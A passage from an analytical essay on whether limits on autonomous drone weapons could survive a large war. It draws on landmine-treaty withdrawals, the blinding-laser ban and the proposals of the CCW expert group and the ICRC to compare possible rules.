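Defenders of these treaties can fairly argue that the withdrawals do not amount to a collapse. At the end of 2026 the landmine treaty had 162 parties, two fewer than before, because five states had left while Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined. Human Rights Watch counts 94 states that have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* notes that Lebanon joined during a conflict. That is better evidence of commitment than the membership of a country with no enemies.

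The withdrawals were also lawful. Lithuania promised the other parties that it would leave in a "transparent and legal manner", and it did. The departing states gave reasons and waited six months, during which other governments could try to change their minds. Withdrawing openly in this way leaves the ban intact for the remaining parties. The departing states must still obey the general laws of war, and Lithuania said it would fence, mark and record its minefields under an older CCW protocol on mines.

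But most parties don't expect an invasion, so their number is weak evidence of how well the ban holds under pressure. Eight parties had a land border with Russia in early 2025. Five have left, and Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty. The two that stayed are Belarus, Russia's ally, and Norway. Norway shows that a country that fears Russia can keep the ban, though its border with Russia is short and remote. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls the five departures the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

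The reply is also weakest where a limit on autonomy would matter most. A treaty that Norway and Lebanon keep protects people there, but it does little for a Ukrainian or Russian village if the armies nearby have not joined it or ignore it.

### How a limit on autonomy would give way

| How the rule gave way | Warning to other states | What others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Open withdrawal (five states, landmines) | Six months | The notice, and later purchases of mines |
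| Disputed suspension (Ukraine, landmines) | Under three weeks from the president's decree | The notice, and mines on the ground |
| Denied breach (Russia, tear gas) | None | Grenades, soil and witnesses |

A treaty that required a person to choose each target would mostly lead to breaches that states deny, rather than open withdrawals. A state that withdraws openly faces criticism from allies and months of delay. Open withdrawal is still worthwhile for landmines because an army can't lay millions of them in secret, and the Baltic governments wanted Russia to know about the mines, which they hoped would deter an attack. A mode that lets drones search for their own targets often requires no new factory. An army could install it in drones that already carry guidance modules and gain nearly all the military benefit without telling anyone.

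The denial would also be easier to sustain than Russia's denial over tear gas. CS leaves residue that two laboratories can identify months later, but a drone's choice of target leaves no trace outside the drone's memory. The guard at Mariivka could trace the drone across the river because it was broadcasting video to its pilot, and a drone that flew and chose its target on its own would have sent no video. In many cases the government would not need to lie, because the definitions leave room to argue that an operator had chosen the target.

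Some states would probably still set aside a limit openly. Ukraine suspended the landmine treaty in public when it could have kept promising investigations, and Fedorov talked freely about the tests in Crimea. A democracy that buys drones from more than 200 companies, with money from allied governments, would struggle to keep a widespread practice secret. If Ukraine decided that it needed software to choose targets, it might claim a right to do so in self-defence, as it did with mines. But its enemy might already have let software choose targets in secret, and neither side would know which had done it first.

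## Which limits on autonomy could survive a large war

If neither army can tell whether the other has let software choose targets, a limit lasts only when each army has its own reasons to keep it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared rules that lasted with rules that collapsed, from the medieval ban on crossbows to the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. They found that states want a limit when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value. Even then, the limit tends to last only if it is clear, states are able to obey it and can see whether others do, and few states need to agree.

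These findings and the earlier cases suggest four questions to ask about any limit on drones. How many more drones would a force need, or how many more targets would it miss, if it obeyed the limit under jamming? Could the enemy see a breach? Which permitted weapons could do the same job? Would a sensible commander keep to the rule anyway?

### Five limits and four tests

The table applies these questions to five limits that armies, diplomats or the ICRC have tried or proposed. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far.

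| Limit | Cost under heavy jamming | Can the enemy see a breach? | Permitted substitutes | Force's own interest in complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person selects every target | High | Rarely | Good near the front, poor far behind it | Strong near its own troops, weak elsewhere |
| No autonomous attacks on people | Low, but rising as cameras improve | Sometimes | Many | Strong |
| Autonomous attacks only within a set area and time | Low | The place of the strike, but not the boundary | Smaller areas and more flights | Strong |
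| No new targets after the link is lost | High | Rarely | Good near the front, poor far behind it | Moderate |
| No weapons whose behaviour cannot be predicted | Low | Almost never | Tested software | Very strong |

The rule that a person selects every target is among the hardest to keep. Near the front, fibre-optic drones, relays and laser-guided shells can do much of what a drone that searches for its own targets would do. None of them can reach a lorry moving 200 kilometres behind the front, so an army that followed the rule and had no satellite links would have to let the lorry go. States have not agreed to a rule this strict. Turkey's delegate said that the expert group's references to control and human judgement "should not be read as requiring constant direct human control", according to an automatic UN transcript.

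A ban on choosing new targets after the link is lost would be just as much of a disadvantage in attacks where jamming prevents lock-on. It would be less of a disadvantage only while the link works, when one operator can supervise several drones and let the software choose. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the CCW's expert group, included a version of this ban, the rule on mission changes whose absence from the final text Norway regretted. An army could get round that rule by defining the mission broadly, for example as "any military vehicle", so that no target would count as new. It could also remove the link before take-off, as Russia did with the Molniyas, so that the ban would never take effect.

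One advantage of the rule is that an enemy jammer crew would have reason to suspect a violation if a drone swerved towards a new target inside the jammed area, because the crew knows when and where it was transmitting. It still couldn't prove that the pilot had lost the video feed.

Limits on area and time would be easier to keep, because the battery already restricts how long a drone can search and commanders want to know where their own drones might strike. A time limit can also protect civilians. Suppose 60 civilian vehicles an hour use a road and the software mistakes 2 per cent of them for military ones. Ten vehicles pass during a 10-minute search, and the chance of at least one mistake is 18 per cent. If a larger drone circles for two hours, the chance is 91 per cent.

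A boundary on a map limits a drone only as precisely as the drone can navigate. If its calculated position may be off by 500 metres, it has to stay 500 metres inside the edge of a 3-kilometre square, which leaves 4 of the 9 square kilometres to search. Outsiders can see where the drone struck but not the boundary its crew drew. The commander could also draw the boundary round a whole district. The GGE on LAWS draft listed duration, geographical scope and the number of attacks among the things to restrict, but it gave no figures. The ICRC would go further and confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present.

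Few commanders would object to a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon whose software can change how it works after launch. Such a weapon would also endanger the army using it, so most armies would avoid it without a treaty, and the ban might change little. The main drawback would be delay, because engineers would have to repeat the tests whenever they retrained the software.

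"Predictable" is harder to define. If a drone consistently attacks the wrong vehicle in one test out of five, its error rate is predictable, although nobody can say which vehicle it will wrongly attack. Unless the rule set a maximum error rate and the conditions for measuring it, an army could call almost any drone predictable.

The ban on autonomous attacks on people does best across the four tests. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning weapons that a person's presence triggers, or whose target profile represents a person. A drone that searched for tanks would remain legal, even though it would kill the crew. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers.

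Armies also have their own reasons to accept this ban. Software that is unreliable at finding soldiers will be even less reliable at telling which side they are on, and enemy soldiers who can't surrender to a drone have more reason to keep fighting. The Anews report on the Geneva talks cites a warning from the UN human rights office that such weapons could reach armed groups and criminals.

An army gives up little by obeying the ban for now, because cheap cameras have trouble picking out people. With the invented analogue camera described earlier, a standing person is less than 4 pixels high at 100 metres and about 7 at 50 metres, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 50 metres in under two seconds. Pilots, artillery and snipers can also attack soldiers without the banned software. An army would give up more if cameras improved, especially if it were short of infantry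 and faced assaults on foot. A breach would be hard to prove, because some modules already recognise infantry to help a pilot choose a target. The best evidence would be a drone with no antenna or cable that dived on a soldier in an empty field.

A second ICRC proposal would constrain armies far more, by restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC wants to protect objects such as a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to its normal use. But both armies in Ukraine also use ordinary pickups, so their autonomous drones could no longer search for much of the traffic on a supply road. Earlier versions of the expert group's draft included this restriction, but the group had removed it by August 2026.

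Writers disagree about whether a ban or a set of detailed rules is more likely to hold. Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans have mostly lasted, while rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances failed because armies at war extended its use to forbidden targets. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, draws on the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines to argue that regulation is more likely than a ban to win compliance from the United States, China and Russia. This argument gets some support from Lithuania, which left the treaty banning antipersonnel mines but promised to keep fencing, marking and recording its minefields under CCW rules.

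The two positions are compatible if the ban is narrow. States could ban autonomous attacks on people and restrict where and when autonomous weapons may attack vehicles.

### The case against limits that nobody can check

Pessimists mainly argue that armies do not give up weapons that work. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) reviews attempts to regulate weapons from poison to nuclear bombs and concludes that a weapon's effectiveness may matter most to whether regulation succeeds. Watts counts a weapon as effective if it wins wars or reaches enemies that other weapons can't. A drone that searches for its own target meets the second criterion because it can reach vehicles that jamming protects from radio-controlled drones.

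Most of his other criteria also suggest that autonomous drones will be hard to regulate. States resist bans on weapons they have already deployed widely, and terminal guidance, which uses much of the same hardware as autonomous drones, is spreading fast. States also rarely ban weapons whose wounds army doctors know how to treat, and a drone's warhead causes the same kinds of wound as a grenade or shell. Notoriety makes weapons easier to regulate, however, and the campaign against "killer robots" has brought autonomous weapons some notoriety.

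In *Autonomous weapons* (2016), Watts applied these criteria to autonomous weapons and judged that states were unlikely to agree to a specific, widely ratified limit in the immediate future. Ten years later, they still have not agreed to one. He gave particular weight to uncertainty about how effective the weapons would be. Governments were reluctant to give up a weapon that might prove decisive. Better evidence may not make a limit more likely, because governments will be even more reluctant if the weapon does prove decisive.

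The pessimists also argue that a secret breach puts the complying side at a disadvantage. Under the earlier assumptions, this disadvantage is large when jamming is heavy. If jamming prevents lock-on in 80 per cent of attacks, an army that launches 1,000 drones gets 150 hits if a person chooses every target and 470 if software chooses in the jammed attacks. If jamming prevents lock-on in only 20 per cent of attacks, the figures are 600 and 680.

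An advantage that large would be hard to hide for long. If the enemy's hits tripled in areas where jamming had been working, commanders there would notice, even if they couldn't tell whether the cause was software or a better radio link. Small breaches might stay secret but would matter less. The army that had kept the limit could also recover quickly, because it could keep a search mode tested and ready to install in days. But commanders might blame software when the enemy had only improved its radios, and then abandon a limit that both sides had been keeping.

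Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting weapons' physical features rather than their software, because a state can change its software after any inspection. For example, states could prevent swarms of small drones that attack people by banning all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Such a ban would be much easier to check, but neither army in Ukraine would accept it while drones carry out most of its strikes.

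### What a limit can do even if armies break it

Supporters of a limit reply that it can be useful even if states sometimes break it. Scharre and Lamberth observe that most arms control agreements have been violated at some point, and that even partly successful ones can reduce the harm to civilians and soldiers. They also found that an agreement's legal status made little or no difference to whether states kept it. If that is right, the loss of a binding treaty at the November conference matters less than campaigners fear, as long as armies adopt the limits in some form.

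An army can build limits into its weapons before a war starts, through what it orders from suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 clause on lost links was an instruction of this kind to designers. Ukrainian or Russian contracts could likewise require manufacturers to lock the search mode so that crews could not switch it on. But the lock would restrain crews much more than governments, because a ministry could unlock every drone with one update.

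Supporters also see value in delaying the weapons' use. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told Reuters (2026) that if states wait, "we will be overtaken by technological developments". Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. Watts found states somewhat more willing to limit weapons they had not yet deployed, which gives some support to acting early. A rule that kept searching drones out of towns for five years and then collapsed would still have spared the people whom less mature software would have hit. But the delay is worth less if the other army ignores the rule.

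A written limit also provides a standard for judging conduct afterwards. The Nuremberg judges could find that Dönitz had broken the submarine rule because the rule existed, although they declined to base his sentence on it. Austria's delegate warned in September that without legal clarity there would be a "myriad of national approaches", according to the United Nations transcript. Each government could then judge its own drones by its own definition of human control.

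Lena Trabucco, who studies law and military technology at the University of Copenhagen, argues that standards need institutions to support them. She contrasts the rule against expanding bullets, which is fragile because enforcement is weak, with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has strong institutions. She places AI weapons between the two because she considers them too diffuse to ban outright but too consequential to ignore. The contrast is less sharp in practice, since the convention's institutions confirmed that tear gas was present in Ukrainian trenches but did not stop its use.

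Morrow's comparisons give little support to the fear that breaking a limit on drones could also weaken respect for other laws of war. Countries that broke one kind of rule seldom provoked the enemy into breaking another. Most of the damage from a failed limit would probably fall on the side that kept it longest.

Ukraine's position shows that a country in a large war can support limits in principle. According to LB.ua, which cites the Guardian, Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol in November 2026. It may have calculated that Russia would block any binding text or accept only a text weak enough to permit Ukraine's own drones.

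### The ban on blinding lasers

Supporters of early action often cite the ban on blinding lasers, which CCW members adopted in 1995 as Protocol IV. The ICRC lists it with the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets among the most effective efforts to ban weapons, because states acted before the weapons were in wide use. Scharre and Lamberth write that the laser ban has worked "remarkably well to date".

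The protocol bans laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye. Watts describes a slow negotiation. Sweden had proposed a ban at the original CCW talks, but other states rejected it, partly because they feared losing the lasers that measure distances and mark targets. The United States resisted until 1995, when its army had at least ten laser weapons in development, apparently intended mainly to disable cameras and sights. Negotiators succeeded once they found wording that did not restrict those uses. By 2015 the protocol had 104 parties, and Russia and Ukraine are both members.

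The ban on blinding lasers does well on all four tests. Watts saw no significant advantage in these lasers over other weapons that fire straight at a visible enemy, so an army gives up almost nothing by complying. Doctors would recognise the injuries. Armies can shoot the enemy instead, or use a "dazzler", a laser that blinds temporarily. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coastguard ship of temporarily blinding some of its sailors with a laser, which China denied, but temporary blinding would not have broken the protocol. The ban also allows either army in Ukraine to use a laser against the camera of an approaching drone, which would be far more useful than blinding a soldier.

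The success of the ban therefore gives little guidance on a limit that becomes hard to obey in war. Historians have rich records of the rules on submarines and bombing because those rules were hard to obey and failed publicly, but they have little to study where a rule was never put under pressure. Counting both kinds together makes limits look more robust than they are. Suppose states adopt 20 limits, a large war makes eight of them hard to obey, and six of those eight collapse. The survival rate is 70 per cent for all 20 limits, but only 25 per cent for the eight that the war tested.

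The record is also biased the other way, because a ban that works early may stop a weapon from ever becoming useful, and nobody then records the ban as a success. If armies had spent 30 years improving blinding lasers, they might have found a use for them that made obeying the ban a military disadvantage. Nobody can check this, but it is the strongest reason to act early on weapons that search for people, which armies have not yet fielded widely. The reason is weaker for software that picks out fuel tanks and vehicles, since Russia has already used such software in a city and Ukraine says it has tested its own.

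### Exemptions, logs, emergency clauses and better radios

Diplomats and armies could make a limit on autonomy more durable by exempting defence against missiles and drones. According to the ICRC, armies already use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, usually with no civilians nearby and with a person supervising who can stop the attack. A navy facing several missiles at once cannot have a sailor approve each shot, so a rule without an exemption would probably fail early in a war, and the rest of the agreement would probably fail with it. The GGE on LAWS draft allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" but did not name any.

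One objection is that the exemption could grow. An interceptor drone carries much the same camera and computer as an attack drone, and a government might argue that destroying the lorry that launches Shaheds is also air defence. Limiting the exemption to uncrewed objects in flight would help, but aircrews would still be in danger. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, heavily automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft by mistake, killing three airmen.

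Flight logs would give later investigators evidence. For each flight, the ground station could store the order, the search area, the software version, the time of any approval and a picture of the target. At 50 kilobytes a flight, Ukraine's 200,000 drones a month would produce about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. An army could also send a neutral body a short code computed from each day's records. The code would reveal nothing about the contents, but if anyone later altered a record, a newly computed code would not match the one the army had sent.

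The draft required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents but did not require logs of this kind. The main objection to logs is that the accused army holds them. It could leave out a forbidden flight, and the codes would not reveal the omission. The record for a drone without a link would end at launch. Courts can usually read only the losing side's archives, as at Nuremberg, and crews who expect a trial may stop keeping honest records.

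An emergency clause would let a state suspend part of a limit openly. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has one. It allows a government to suspend some duties in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, provided it tells the other parties which ones and why. Other duties, such as the ban on torture, can never be suspended. Ukraine used this procedure after Russia invaded in 2022. The landmine treaty has no such clause, and its other parties rejected Ukraine's attempt to suspend it.

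A clause for drones might let an invaded state suspend, for six months at a time, the rule that a person selects every target. The suspension would cover only attacks on vehicles, and the ban on autonomous attacks on people would stay in force. Other governments would then know which rules still applied. There are serious objections to such a clause. The limit matters most in an emergency, and a government that can break it secretly has little reason to announce a suspension. If an honest state did announce one, its enemy could use the announcement as an excuse to break the limit too. The clause would be most useful to democracies that would struggle to keep a breach secret.

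Of these measures, only better radio links reduce the number of hits an army gives up by complying. If they cut the share of attacks in which jamming prevents lock-on from 80 to 20 per cent, the gain from cheating falls from 320 extra hits per 1,000 drones to 80. At the earlier prices, a searching drone costs 650 dollars and hits 47 per cent of the time when jamming prevents 80 per cent of lock-ons, or about 1,380 dollars a hit. A piloted drone with the better link would hit 60 per cent of the time, so an army could spend 830 dollars on each one for the same cost per hit. That is 480 dollars more than a basic radio FPV costs. The extra 480 dollars would have to cover the guidance module as well as the link, and no published price shows whether it would be enough.

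Relying on links between drones and pilots is risky because the enemy partly controls how well the links work, and weakening them may be cheaper than improving every drone's radio. Better links also don't solve a shortage of pilots. But an army would want them even without an agreement, so the money would not be wasted if the limit collapsed, and allies who pay for Ukraine's drones could pay for the radios too.
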